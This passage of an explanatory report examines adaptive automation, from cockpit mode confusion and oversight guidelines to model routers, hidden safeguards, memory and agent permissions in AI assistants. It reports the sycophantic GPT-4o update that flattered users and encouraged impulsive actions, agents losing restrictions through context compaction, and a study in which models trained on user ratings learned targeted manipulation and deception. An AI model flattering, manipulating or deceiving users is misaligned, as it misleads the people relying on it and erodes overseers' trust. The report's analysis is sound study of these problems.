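Sheridan's scale has several options between leaving everything to the operator and taking over silently. The computer can suggest an action (level 4), act if the operator approves (level 5), act unless the operator vetoes the action (level 6), or act first and then inform the operator (level 7). Inagaki and colleagues added level 6.5, at which the computer announces the action as it carries it out, for emergencies that leave no time for a veto but in which a silent action would cause confusion.

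The time available limits who can decide when control shifts. Inagaki notes that an airliner's collision-avoidance system issues an instruction to climb or descend 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, and pilots are expected to respond within five seconds. A collision warning in a car may come only a few seconds before impact, which would make a five-second veto period useless. Drivers also have much less training than pilots, so they are less likely to use a short veto period well.

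Each option also creates a different kind of work. In the earlier example, a detector with 90% sensitivity and specificity fired 140 times in 1,000 minutes, but the operator was overloaded in only 45 of those cases. Suppose this operator misses 40% of messages when overloaded and 10% at other times, and always decides correctly about the messages they notice.

| Result | Approval | Veto | Act and inform |
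|---|---|---|---|
| Needed takeovers that happen, out of 45 | 27 | 45, after a delay | 45 |
| Unneeded takeovers that happen, out of 95 | 0 | About 10 | 95, of which the operator reverses about 86 |
| Times the operator has to press a button | 27 | About 86 | About 86 |

If the operator must approve each takeover, they miss 18 needed ones because they are too busy to answer. If takeovers go ahead unless the operator vetoes them, they get all 18 but have to reject many unneeded ones. Under all three options, they have to read about 113 messages. A more specific detector would remove most of the extra work that comes with a veto, so the best option depends partly on how accurate the detector is. Real operators would also make mistakes, and after enough false proposals many would probably approve or reject them without reading.

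Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki found a similar conflict between goals in a 2001 computer simulation of a nuclear emergency, in which an operator and a computer had to shut off the flow of coolant through a pipe after a steam generator tube burst. Letting the operator veto the computer's action gave the shortest expected time to finish. Having the computer act first and inform the operator afterwards gave the lowest mental workload. The workload figures came from a theory of how tasks compete for attention, not from real operators, so they may leave out the effort of recovering from a surprise.

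Another weakness of asking for approval is that a person can reject good advice. In July 2002 two aircraft were on a collision course over southern Germany. Their collision-avoidance systems coordinated their advice, telling one crew to descend and the other to climb. The second crew instead followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend, and the aircraft collided, killing 71 people. Pilots may disregard this system's advice when they are sure it is wrong, but one crew cannot easily judge advice that is safe only if both crews follow it.

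### Announcing a change and its reason

Whoever makes the decision, the operator needs to find out about it. Silva and Hansman (2015), whose work on flight computers O'Hara and Higgins describe, distinguish three ways in which the operator's belief can come apart from the actual mode:

| What happens | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|
| The machine changes mode and the operator doesn't notice | A noticeable announcement |
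| The operator believes the mode has changed, but it hasn't | Training and routine cross-checks of the active mode |
| The machine changes to one mode and the operator believes it is in another | Both |

An announcement cannot help when the pilot expects a change of control that does not happen. A pilot who presses a button too lightly and expects the machine to take over fuel monitoring will hear nothing and may take the silence as normal. A permanent display of whether the pilot or the machine is doing each task would help more, if the pilot reads and understands it.

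Giving the reason for a change should help operators learn the rules, and lets them judge whether a takeover makes sense. Roth and others (2004) found that people using software to plan drone missions needed to know its reasons, and to be able to modify its plans, before they could judge whether its actions were appropriate. Johnson recommends that adaptive systems display a short explanation such as "Assisting because high workload detected", and reports that one study found people used a decision aid correctly more often when it had a simple display of this kind. This is weak evidence for adaptive automation. Operators also have no obvious way to check "high workload detected", whereas they can check a message like "Engine 2 has failed" against other instruments.

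Inagaki's analysis of adaptive cruise control shows what a useful display might contain. Suppose a driver's car is following car A when car C cuts in between them. The system may be following A, C or neither, and the driver may believe any of these three things, so there are nine combinations, and the driver is wrong in six. The most obviously dangerous is the one where the driver doesn't brake because they think the system has detected C, while the system is still keeping its distance from A. A display that marks the car being followed would reveal this mismatch, but a light showing only that cruise control is on would not. Even when the system is following C and the driver knows it, the driver's car may hit C if C cut in too sharply.

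Information can also flow from the operator to the machine. Revesman and Greenstein compared two methods in 1986. In the first, operators told the computer what they planned to do. This made communication between them precise but could add to the operators' work. In the second, the computer predicted the operators' actions from a model, which required nothing from them, but a wrong prediction could cause a new surprise.

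In a military project, Miller and Funk studied helicopter crews and found that they spent about a third of their time talking about plans, intentions and who was doing what. The researchers then added a small display to an experimental cockpit assistant. It showed four items: the type of mission the assistant had inferred, and the most important current task for the pilot, the co-pilot and the assistant itself. The crew could correct any of these with a button. Eight pilots tested the display in a realistic simulator. They liked it and rated their workload lower with it, but did not think they performed any better. The result is promising because correcting one wrong item takes much less effort than describing every plan. However, the study had few pilots and relied on their own ratings, so it does not show that the display prevented mode errors.

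### When announcements become the problem

Frequent announcements take up the attention that adaptation is supposed to save. In the steering experiment with the best-known EEG index, the system switched about every 14 seconds. If each switch had been announced and people had needed five seconds to take that in, they would have spent more than a third of their time on announcements. A warning before each switch would have taken even more time.

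Maere and others (2010) found that prompts from automation harmed performance when they came too quickly. Prompts that came too rarely also harmed it, because people lacked information they needed. Letting operators set the rate helped, though an operator who turns it down during a busy period may forget to turn it up again.

The machine can also hold back less urgent messages. Dorneich and others (2012) tested this in simulated infantry missions. Participants had to navigate, count the people they saw and keep track of manoeuvres while receiving three to eight messages a minute. When EEG and heart signals indicated high workload, the system let only important messages through on the radio and sent the rest as text to read later. People did better on their priority tasks but knew less about the lower-priority ones, which the researchers considered an acceptable trade-off. The method depends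 on the software ranking messages correctly, and in an unforeseen situation the designers may have ranked an important message low.

Researchers call this part of design "etiquette", meaning that automation should communicate patiently and avoid needless interruptions, as a considerate colleague would. Miller and Funk drew up twelve rules from their work on the helicopter assistant. According to several of these, interruptions should be rare, should not repeat what the user already knows and should allow for differences between users. Others concern mistakes, which should be few, easy for the user to correct and never repeated.

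The analogy with a colleague has limits. O'Hara and Higgins point out that researchers do not agree on what makes a good human team, and that machines differ from human team members in important ways. A co-pilot can see that the captain is struggling and wait, and will keep trying to help in a situation nobody has met before. A machine can recognise the struggle and wait only as well as its sensors allow. It usually cannot keep trying to help in a new situation, and it cannot take responsibility for the result.

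### Earlier warnings and fewer configurations

Announcing a change in advance gives the operator time to prepare or object. This works well when a predictable event triggers the change. For example, a system could announce, two minutes before a descent begins, that it will take over fuel monitoring. It works badly when the trigger is a fluctuating estimate of workload. If the machine warns the operator at 0.55 and takes over at 0.62, an estimate that wavers between 0.57 and 0.61 keeps the warning on without any takeover, and the operator will probably learn to ignore it.

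Designers can also make changes easier to predict by offering few enough configurations that a crew can practise every transition, though nobody knows how many are too many. Delegation uses the same idea, because everyone can learn the plays beforehand. Higgins, O'Hara and Hughes note in *Safety Evaluations of Adaptive Automation* that predefined configurations are somewhat general and may not suit the situation exactly. Operators could tailor the help precisely if they could define new configurations while working, but this might take a lot of effort, and training could not cover every possibility.

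Simple controls matter too. In a 2012 experiment by Mosier and others, professional pilots used either an easy or a clumsy interface to a flight computer. The clumsy interface had no effect on situation awareness in routine conditions, but reduced it when the pilots had to do something unexpected. Tests of an adaptive system in routine conditions could therefore miss the harm that a poor interface causes.

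### Taking control back

If a change is wrong, the operator needs a quick way to reverse it. Saghafian and colleagues report the view that control can pass to the machine as long as the person can always take it back smoothly. An override is probably the most valuable of these remedies, because it works whether the cause is a broken sensor, a bad rule or an unforeseen situation. But it helps only operators who have noticed the change and know how to use the override under pressure.

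The 1994 crash of an Airbus A300 at Nagoya, Japan, shows the danger of an autopilot that stays on when the pilot pushes against it. While landing, the pilot accidentally put the autopilot into go-around mode, which makes the aircraft climb away from the runway. The pilot knew which mode was active but did not cancel it correctly, and pushed the nose down to continue the landing. The autopilot compensated as it would for a disturbance, using the stabiliser at the tail to push the nose up. The pilot and autopilot kept counteracting each other until the aircraft stalled and crashed, killing 264 people. Because the pilot already knew the mode, a clearer announcement would have made little difference, but an autopilot that disconnected after a firm push on the controls would have ended the conflict.

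That rule also has drawbacks. A pilot could disconnect the autopilot by leaning on the controls and then believe the autopilot was still flying the aircraft. If the override were too sensitive in the system that keeps fighter aircraft from hitting the ground, an unconscious pilot slumped over the stick could override the system.

In adaptive automation, the designer must also decide what happens after an override. If an operator rejects a takeover while the workload estimate is still above the trigger threshold, the machine could take the task again at once. A minimum dwell time in manual control after each override would prevent this, with an exception for emergencies.

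### What US guidelines require

Several US agencies have turned these ideas into guidelines. For nuclear plants, the main text is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines*. Its third revision (O'Hara and Fleger, 2020) was still the latest in November 2025. NRC staff use it to review control rooms, but it is not legally binding.

It contains five guidelines on adaptive automation. Designers should define the roles of people and machines in advance and give operators controls for changing the automation. If the automation can change without the operator's request, the system should give notice early enough for an override, identify the trigger and what has changed, and confirm that the change has happened. Higgins and colleagues examined whether such guidance was enough for a safety review:

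| Subject | Guidance for reviewers | Judgement of Higgins and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Notice, reason and confirmation | A specific guideline on each | Sufficient |
| Roles defined in advance | A specific guideline | Sufficient in outline, but should mention the benefits of flexibility |
| Number of configurations | None | Insufficient |
| How long a configuration should last | A general warning that switching has a mental cost | Insufficient |
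| Choice of trigger | None | Insufficient |
| Threshold | The same general warning | Insufficient |

A reviewer can check whether a system announces its changes, but has little basis for judging whether it changes too often or for good reasons. The system's decisions about when to change determine how many announcements it makes.

The aviation guidelines are broader but contradict one another in places. FAA guidance from 2003 recommends giving the most help when workload is highest, but it also warns against introducing help unexpectedly or when the user may not want it, and against interrupting people when their workload is high. A designer could follow all three recommendations by asking the user to approve each kind of help before the flight, but the guidance does not explain how to choose between them when they conflict. One guideline suggests stepping in when the user ignores a critical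 amount of information, but leaves the designers of each system to define that amount.

The same document reflects both sides of the argument over authority. It requires that automation not remove the user from command. For tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, it recommends that automation do no more than suggest an action. But it allows automation to veto a user's actions without an override if "there is not enough time for the user to make a decision", and cites Inagaki's work in support. The exception is sensible, though a designer who wants to avoid the work of building a good override could apply it too broadly. The agency reissued the whole standard in December 2016, in a version by Ahlstrom (2016).

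On this subject, NASA's standard for spacecraft requires only that operators be informed of the automation's status, including when it changes level. Researchers disagree about who should control these changes. In 2007 Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo advised that adaptive systems should at first ask for permission or allow a veto, except for specific safety responses. In 2009 Steinhauser and others recommended letting the system control the adaptation, with people able to intervene when it fails to recognise new conditions. O'Hara and Higgins found the first approach more reasonable for the time being, because machines could not yet measure an operator's state reliably in a working control room.

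### Products that change after approval

These guidelines mostly concern machines that switch between configurations under fixed rules. Software that learns can change those rules, so patients or workers may later encounter a different version from the one a regulator approved.

In 2022 the US Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration the power to approve some future changes to medical devices in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its application for the device. The agency's guidance on AI software, finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, recommends that the plan describe the changes, set out a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A plan might, for example, let a manufacturer retrain a monitor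 that detects irregular heartbeats if the new version misses no more cases than the old one on a fixed set of tests.

This applies Inagaki's idea of prior approval to a regulator instead of an operator. It limits what can change, but an approved update can still surprise a doctor. An updated monitor may miss different cases even if it misses no more overall, and a doctor who learned the old version's weaknesses would be relying on an outdated mental model. The guidance recommends that manufacturers tell users about such plans and updates.

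The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Its introductory text describes adaptiveness as an ability to learn that lets the system change during use. A system that takes over a task when workload reaches a fixed threshold is adaptive automation but not adaptive in this sense, although it may fall under the Act for other reasons.

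Three of the Act's provisions for high-risk systems are most relevant here. Article 14 requires designs that let people understand the system's limits, stay alert to the risk of relying on it too much, override its output and stop it safely. Article 15 requires developers of systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce the risk that biased output will feed back into the system's data and distort later results. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but exempts changes to a learning system if the provider specified them in advance and included them in the first assessment. None of these provisions specifically requires users to be told each time a system changes how it shares a task with them.

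The 2024 text set August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk uses, such as recruitment and the safe operation of electricity supplies, and August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Aircraft and cars, the source of most of the evidence on mode confusion, remain mainly under their own safety laws, so the Act's rules on oversight and feedback loops do not apply directly to them.

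## AI assistants and agents that change state without the user noticing

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude also change state by themselves. A single chat window can give access to several models, the trained programs that write the answers. The user may not know which model replied, how long it worked on the question or what information about them it had retained. An agent is an assistant that can also take actions, such as running code or sending messages, so its users need to know what it may do without their approval.

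When an assistant's model changes, the assistant still writes the answer and the user still decides whether to rely on it. But a weaker model's answers usually need more checking, and a user who has not noticed the change has no reason to check more. A change in an agent's permissions, by contrast, directly changes how work is divided between the agent and the user.

| State | What can change it | What the user sees | Error that can follow |
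|---|---|---|---|
| Which model answers | A safety check, a usage limit or an automatic choice | A notice in some products, nothing in others | Trusting a weaker model as if it were the stronger one |
| How long it reasons | The user's setting, an automatic choice or the company's adjustments | The name of the setting, and sometimes signs of reasoning | Assuming that a hard question got careful treatment |
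| What it remembers | Past chats, saved facts and linked accounts | Some of the sources it used | Taking an answer tailored to the user for a general one |
| What has dropped out of its context | The length of the conversation | The whole conversation, still on the screen | Relying on an early instruction that the model no longer has |
| What it may do | The user, a default or an administrator | Requests for approval, or none | Waiting for a request that never comes |
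| Which version is in use | An update by the company | Often the same name as before | Relying on experience with the old version |

The triggers and displays in the table come mostly from the companies' documentation. The errors are inferences from research on pilots and other operators, because the documentation records what changed but not what users believed.

### OpenAI's automatic router

Before GPT-5, paying ChatGPT users chose among models such as GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced these with a single system. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), a fast model answered most questions, a reasoning model worked through harder ones step by step, and a router chose between them. The router's choice depended on the type of conversation, the difficulty of the question, the need for tools and any explicit request. An ordinary-looking phrase like "think hard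 about this" could therefore change the model. Once users reached their usage limit, smaller "mini" models answered their questions.

OpenAI also kept training the router on signals such as users switching models manually, so a rule that a user had worked out about its behaviour in August might no longer hold in October.

OpenAI had explained the router in a launch announcement, but users needed the information when they were reading an answer. Fortune (2025) reported that many users took GPT-5 for a single model. Developers complained of worse performance, and many people blamed the router. The Decoder later wrote that many users had found the system opaque and that it had not always picked the most capable model. Woods and Sarter had found a similar problem in cockpits, where information was available but took work to find and interpret. The press reports establish that people complained,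 but not how often the router chose badly or how often users were wrong about which model had answered.

By the autumn of 2025, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the router was also sending parts of conversations that showed signs of acute distress to reasoning models and, from October, to an updated version of the fast model. It did this even when users had selected a different non-reasoning model. ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. A banner announcing the switch might be unwelcome in such a conversation, but people rarely ask about a change unless they already suspect one.

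In mid-2026, ChatGPT still gave users incomplete feedback about which model was answering, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*. ChatGPT always showed a trace of its reasoning when users selected the reasoning model by hand, but not always when the router selected it and the reasoning was brief. A missing trace could therefore mean that either model had answered. On Enterprise plans, OpenAI also let administrators redirect the router's reasoning requests to a smaller model, so an employee's answers could get worse because someone else had changed a setting.

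OpenAI gradually withdrew the router's main function. In December 2025, as Gizmodo reported, the company stopped automatically sending harder questions from free and Go users to the reasoning model. In March 2026, it redesigned the menu and moved the automatic option into a settings panel. On 14 September 2026, it ended automatic switching for Plus and Pro users too, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. As of late 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* states that Plus and Pro users choose the amount of thinking with a slider, while Business customers can still let ChatGPT add thinking automatically.

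For most individual users, then, OpenAI has replaced adaptive automation with adaptable automation, but some automatic changes remain. ChatGPT can switch models for safety, and it may continue with another model when a user reaches a limit. On the $200 plan, it automatically switches users who have used up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro to GPT-5.6 at a medium level of thinking. In July 2026 OpenAI also introduced a fallback model that did not appear in the menu, so users could get answers from a model they could not select, even to compare it with the usual one.

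OpenAI said in December that the withdrawal was "to maximize choice", while Gizmodo attributed it to cost, so it does not prove that people were unable to follow the router. Leaving the choice to users also has a drawback. If ChatGPT users are as reluctant to change settings as the operators in Saghafian and colleagues' review, many will leave the slider where it is and get quick answers to questions that needed more thought.

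### Claude Fable 5 and the hidden safeguard

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model at the time. Anthropic considered some of the model's abilities, such as exploiting software flaws, too dangerous for unrestricted use, so separate AI systems called classifiers screened requests. If a classifier detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. In its launch announcement, Anthropic promised to tell users about each switch and said that switches happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

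Anthropic deliberately set a low threshold for switching to a weaker model, as the designers of most alarms do. Silicon Canals reported that routine questions about mitochondria, mRNA vaccines and cancer went to that model.

The safeguard against helping others to develop frontier AI worked differently. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quoted its original description from Fable 5's system card, a 319-page safety document. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would reduce the quality of the answers, for instance by modifying the prompt or adjusting the model's internal activity, and this would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

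Those figures, though small, imply a large effect on a few customers. If the affected organisations accounted for 0.1% of all traffic, about 30% of their requests would have received weakened answers. These organisations probably used Claude more than the average customer, which would lower that share. Even so, an engineer there who received a poor answer could not have known whether the idea was bad or Anthropic had weakened the reply.

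*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes criticism from open-source researchers and from AI safety experts who usually agree with Anthropic. Many objected to the secrecy because they expected a tool either to do what they asked or to tell them it would not. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected to the restriction itself, since Anthropic could still use its best model for research it was hindering elsewhere. About a day after the launch, Anthropic apologised, called its decision "the wrong tradeoff" and made the safeguard visible. This addressed the complaint about secrecy but not Howard's objection. By 11 June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) described switching all these kinds of request to an Opus model and notifying the user.

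One argument for hiding a safeguard is that people trying to get round it could learn from a notice which wording to change. But the same argument applies to safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons, and Anthropic had announced those switches from the start.

The visible triggers soon changed too. On 12 June Anthropic suspended the model for everyone after the US government imposed export controls on it. Access returned on 1 July with a new classifier, which Anthropic had trained to block a way of bypassing the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic warned in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. A user who had learned in June what triggered a switch would have had to relearn it in July, even though the model's name had not changed.

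Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes the rules as of late 2026, when the current version was Fable 5.2. Requests about offensive cybersecurity go to Opus 4.8, and those about biology or frontier AI development go to the newer Opus 5. The user sees a notice, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. Users can turn automatic switching off, in which case a blocked request pauses the conversation. Developers using Claude's API have to set up switching themselves. Until they do, a blocked request stops and the API returns a reason.

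Two details could still surprise users. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including memory, files and search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger a switch. After a switch, the conversation stays on Opus until the user changes it back. This prevents repeated switching, but a user who overlooks the notice may continue with the weaker model for hours. Chat users may overlook fewer changes than pilots do, because the notice appears in the text they are reading, but this is an inference, not a measurement.

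### Settings and versions that keep their names

A user can also choose a setting correctly and later get different behaviour from it. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the time GPT-5.2 spent reasoning at its Standard and Light settings because it had observed that users preferred faster answers. The same update shortened the Extended setting by mistake. The setting's label did not change, and users who chose it got less reasoning for 25 days, until OpenAI restored it on 4 February. The January change first appears in OpenAI's model release notes in an entry from that day.

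Options such as "Latest" are meant to point to different models over time. When GPT-6 arrived in ChatGPT in October 2026, OpenAI moved everyone who had selected "Latest" to the new model and kept those who had explicitly selected GPT-5.6 on that model. Two colleagues who had been using the same model could then get different answers, though neither had changed a setting. After OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 in March 2026, old chats that had used it also continued on newer models, and the company later warned on a help page that outputs may differ when people resume older chats.

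Some updates cause problems. In April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o because of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user. In June it withdrew a version of its o4-mini model after less than a week because automated monitoring had detected more content flags. In early 2026 Anthropic quietly changed Claude Code, its programming agent, and faced complaints from developers who, Goldman reports, thought the tool had become worse.

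Even announced changes are hard to follow. OpenAI's notes for ChatGPT have entries on 50 separate dates between July and October 2026, or about one every two and a half days. Most concern new features, which makes the important changes to model behaviour easier to miss.

### What the assistant remembers and what it has lost

An assistant with memory can use facts from earlier conversations, so two people who ask the same question may get different answers. This is useful when someone has already explained their diet and wants a recipe. It can mislead them when they want a neutral opinion and the assistant draws on beliefs they have shared.

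In 2026 OpenAI added a "memory sources" display to ChatGPT. It shows users some of the context behind a personalised answer, according to The AI Track's *OpenAI Makes GPT-5.5 Instant the Default ChatGPT Model*. Because the list is partial, users can confirm that a listed memory played a role but cannot rule out the influence of an unlisted one.

Changes to memory settings can also be delayed. ChatGPT lets people restrict a project to memories from that project alone, but OpenAI warns that the change may not take effect for a few hours. Someone who changes the setting before discussing a sensitive subject may wrongly assume that it already applies. As in the cockpit, announcing each change when it happens would not correct this mistake, because the change has not happened yet.

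Limited context creates the opposite problem, because information is lost. The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once, measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words. OpenAI gave free users of GPT-5.5's fast model a window of 16,000 tokens, or roughly 12,000 English words, and Plus subscribers 32,000 tokens. If each question and answer together took 800 tokens, the free window would be full after 20 exchanges and the Plus window after 40. The software would then have to drop or shorten earlier parts of the conversation.

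An instruction such as "never change the figures in column C" can drop out of the model's context window while the user can still scroll up and read it, so the user may naturally assume that the model can read it too. The model had a much larger window in reasoning mode, but only if the user had selected that mode by hand, not if a router had switched to it.

Agents that work for a long time often shorten their own records as they go. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model from November 2025, used compaction, which replaces earlier material with a shorter version, to continue across several context windows. An agent could lose a restriction this way while still following the main goal, and its next few actions might look normal.

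### Approving, interrupting and delegating

An agent's permissions determine which actions it can take alone. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting approval fatigue, in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. Users can confine the agent to a protected area called a sandbox, switch off all permission requests, or use auto mode, in which software determines which actions may go ahead.

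Willison agreed in August 2026 that auto mode was better than constant approval requests, but pointed out that it would still have failed to prevent the action in 11% of cases. Auto mode is also harder to predict than approving everything or nothing, because the user needs some idea of which actions the software will classify as safe.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people supervised agents across millions of interactions. People with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.

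Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy in which new users check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, and it suggests that experienced users have not simply stopped watching, but the figures do not show that they watch more closely. If a new user's turn contained 5 actions and an experienced user's contained 20, interrupting 5% and 9% of turns respectively would mean one interruption per 100 actions for the new user and about one per 220 for the experienced user.

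People who reach 750 sessions liked the tool enough to keep using it, so some of them may have been more trusting from the start. Anthropic also used Claude to classify much of the data, and most of the strongest findings come from this one product.

The longest periods of independent work by agents are getting longer. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes in January 2026, up from under 25 minutes in October 2025. Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions fell from an average of 5.4 per session to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while success on the hardest tasks doubled. In software that other companies had built on Claude, people were involved in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex.

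People may have to be less involved in complex work, since nobody can carefully approve thousands of small steps. As a result, they see less of what the agent does in the tasks where a misunderstanding is probably hardest to detect afterwards.

The agent can also hand control back to the user. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than people interrupted it. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, the most common reason it stopped was to offer a choice between approaches (35%). A well-timed question gives the user an accurate view of what the agent is about to do, although Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong time.

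The most common reason people interrupted Claude was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). The published list of common reasons has no category for surprise at the agent's permissions or current state. Some of the corrections may have followed such surprises, but the data don't show how many.

Defaults also affect what users expect. On 14 September 2026 OpenAI changed the default permission for new connections to ChatGPT's health feature. Unless the user has chosen otherwise, ChatGPT can now use connected medical information when relevant without asking each time, though it still asks before a sensitive action such as emailing the data to someone. OpenAI explained that more than 70% of users had already chosen this setting. The new default saves those users a step, but the others have to know the setting exists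 before they can change it.

### How far the comparison with cockpits holds

The similarities between cockpit automation and AI assistants are well documented, but there is much less direct evidence here about the people using them.

| Claim about AI assistants and agents | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| They change state without a command from the user | The companies' documentation |
| Displays may leave out a change or its cause | The companies' documentation |
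| Some users misunderstood which model they were using | Press reports of users' reactions to GPT-5 |
| People approve more automatically as they gain experience | Anthropic's usage data |
| Users overlook notices or fail to understand them | Inference from studies of pilots |
| Users who mostly monitor an agent recover more slowly when it fails | Inference from experiments with other automation |

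The conditions that Woods and Sarter associated with surprises can all occur together in an assistant. To test directly whether users notice changes, researchers could copy the Boeing 747 experiment. They would change the assistant's model or one of its permissions during a task, record whether people look at the notice, and then ask them what had changed.

The problem is worse for assistants than for autopilots in some ways. Airline pilots had weeks of training and still could not predict some of their autopilot's behaviour, whereas most people start using an assistant with no training. An aircraft also has a finite number of modes, but an assistant's memory and context consist of text, which can vary without limit, so nobody could list every state for a model checker or a training course.

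Language models can also give different answers to the same question when nothing has changed, so the quality of one answer is weak evidence of whether the usual model or a weaker one wrote it. Complaints are also hard to interpret, because users can blame a hidden change that never happened.

When an aircraft flies through its target altitude, the pilot's mistake is visible, but a user may not notice that an answer came from a weaker model, because it can look just as fluent as a stronger model's. Programming is a partial exception, because a program may fail its tests. A reader who does not know the original document has no similar way to notice that a legal summary omits a clause.

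Designers let pilots override an autopilot because it normally serves the pilot's aims. Some of an assistant's safeguards, however, exist to stop the user from doing harm, so a full override would defeat their purpose. Anthropic's setting reflects this by letting users choose whether a blocked request goes to another model or pauses, but not whether Fable answers it. The cockpit research still supports telling honest users what has happened, even where it does not support letting them reverse it.

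Other differences make assistants safer. Someone reading a chat can usually take as long as they like to check an answer, while the crew at Bangalore had ten seconds. In Anthropic's data, only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible. But if each action had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a task with 100 actions would have about a 55% chance of including at least one irreversible action.

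When agents work unattended, users lose much of the time they would otherwise have to notice and correct unexpected behaviour. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced "dots", agents that continue working between conversations. It also lets users set up automated tasks that start when something changes in a connected app. A pilot who is wrong about the autopilot's mode is at least in the cockpit when the aircraft starts to behave oddly, but an agent's user may have given the instruction days earlier and may return only when the work is finished.

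## AI systems that learn from their users' reactions

Adaptive automation in a cockpit changes who does a task, but its designers set the aim, such as a safe landing. An AI assistant that learns from its users changes what it says and sometimes its aim. It learns from users' approval of its answers, their continued use and the preferences it has stored about them.

Learning from users' reactions removes an independent check on the system's performance. If a cockpit system misjudges a pilot's workload, altitude and airspeed still show how the flight is going. But when an assistant learns from users' approval, a wrong answer that they like counts as a success.

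### How a reaction becomes behaviour

Users' reactions can change an assistant through training, which affects everyone who uses the model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process. The model writes answers, and several reward signals score them for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. One of these signals can come from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Training then makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, and the result depends on how much weight the company gives each signal.

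Memory changes the assistant's behaviour for one person without retraining. Software extracts short notes from a conversation, stores them and adds the relevant ones to later requests. A note might record that the user thinks their manager is hostile.

When an assistant learns from a user's reaction, the user's next reaction is to a changed assistant. The user may change too. Drivers sped up when a car helped them steer, and people used to an assistant's agreement may likewise become less tolerant of correction.

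Approval can rise while accuracy falls. Suppose users state a belief in each of 1,000 questions, and 700 of these beliefs are right. Suppose also that they approve of 90% of the answers that agree with them and 50% of those that correct them.

| How the assistant behaves | Accurate answers | Approved answers |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects every mistaken belief | 100% | 78% |
| Corrects half of them | 85% | 84% |
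| Always agrees | 70% | 90% |

A company that looked only at approval would see steady improvement. If users then got used to agreement and approved of only 30% of corrections, going back to the first version would bring approval to 72%, lower than before the changes began. The longer the drift continues, the worse a return to accuracy may look in the company's figures.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

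OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025 and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. It flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI published two explanations.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on 29 April. It said that OpenAI had tried to make the model's default personality more intuitive and had relied too much on short-term feedback. The second, on 2 May, said that the update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

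This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment. Neither account includes a test that separates the effects of the changes, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI also said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that the company had no evidence that memory increased it broadly.

The update had passed most of its tests. Automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI went with the favourable figures over the testers' impressions and released the update. As in the invented example, users' approval could not reveal the problem because it had helped cause it.

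By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process, to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the figures looked good, and to announce even subtle updates. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help when users come to regret following bad advice, but users who never discover the advice was bad may stay satisfied.

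### Models that learned whom to mislead

An earlier experiment had shown that training on approval could produce worse behaviour than flattery. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users.

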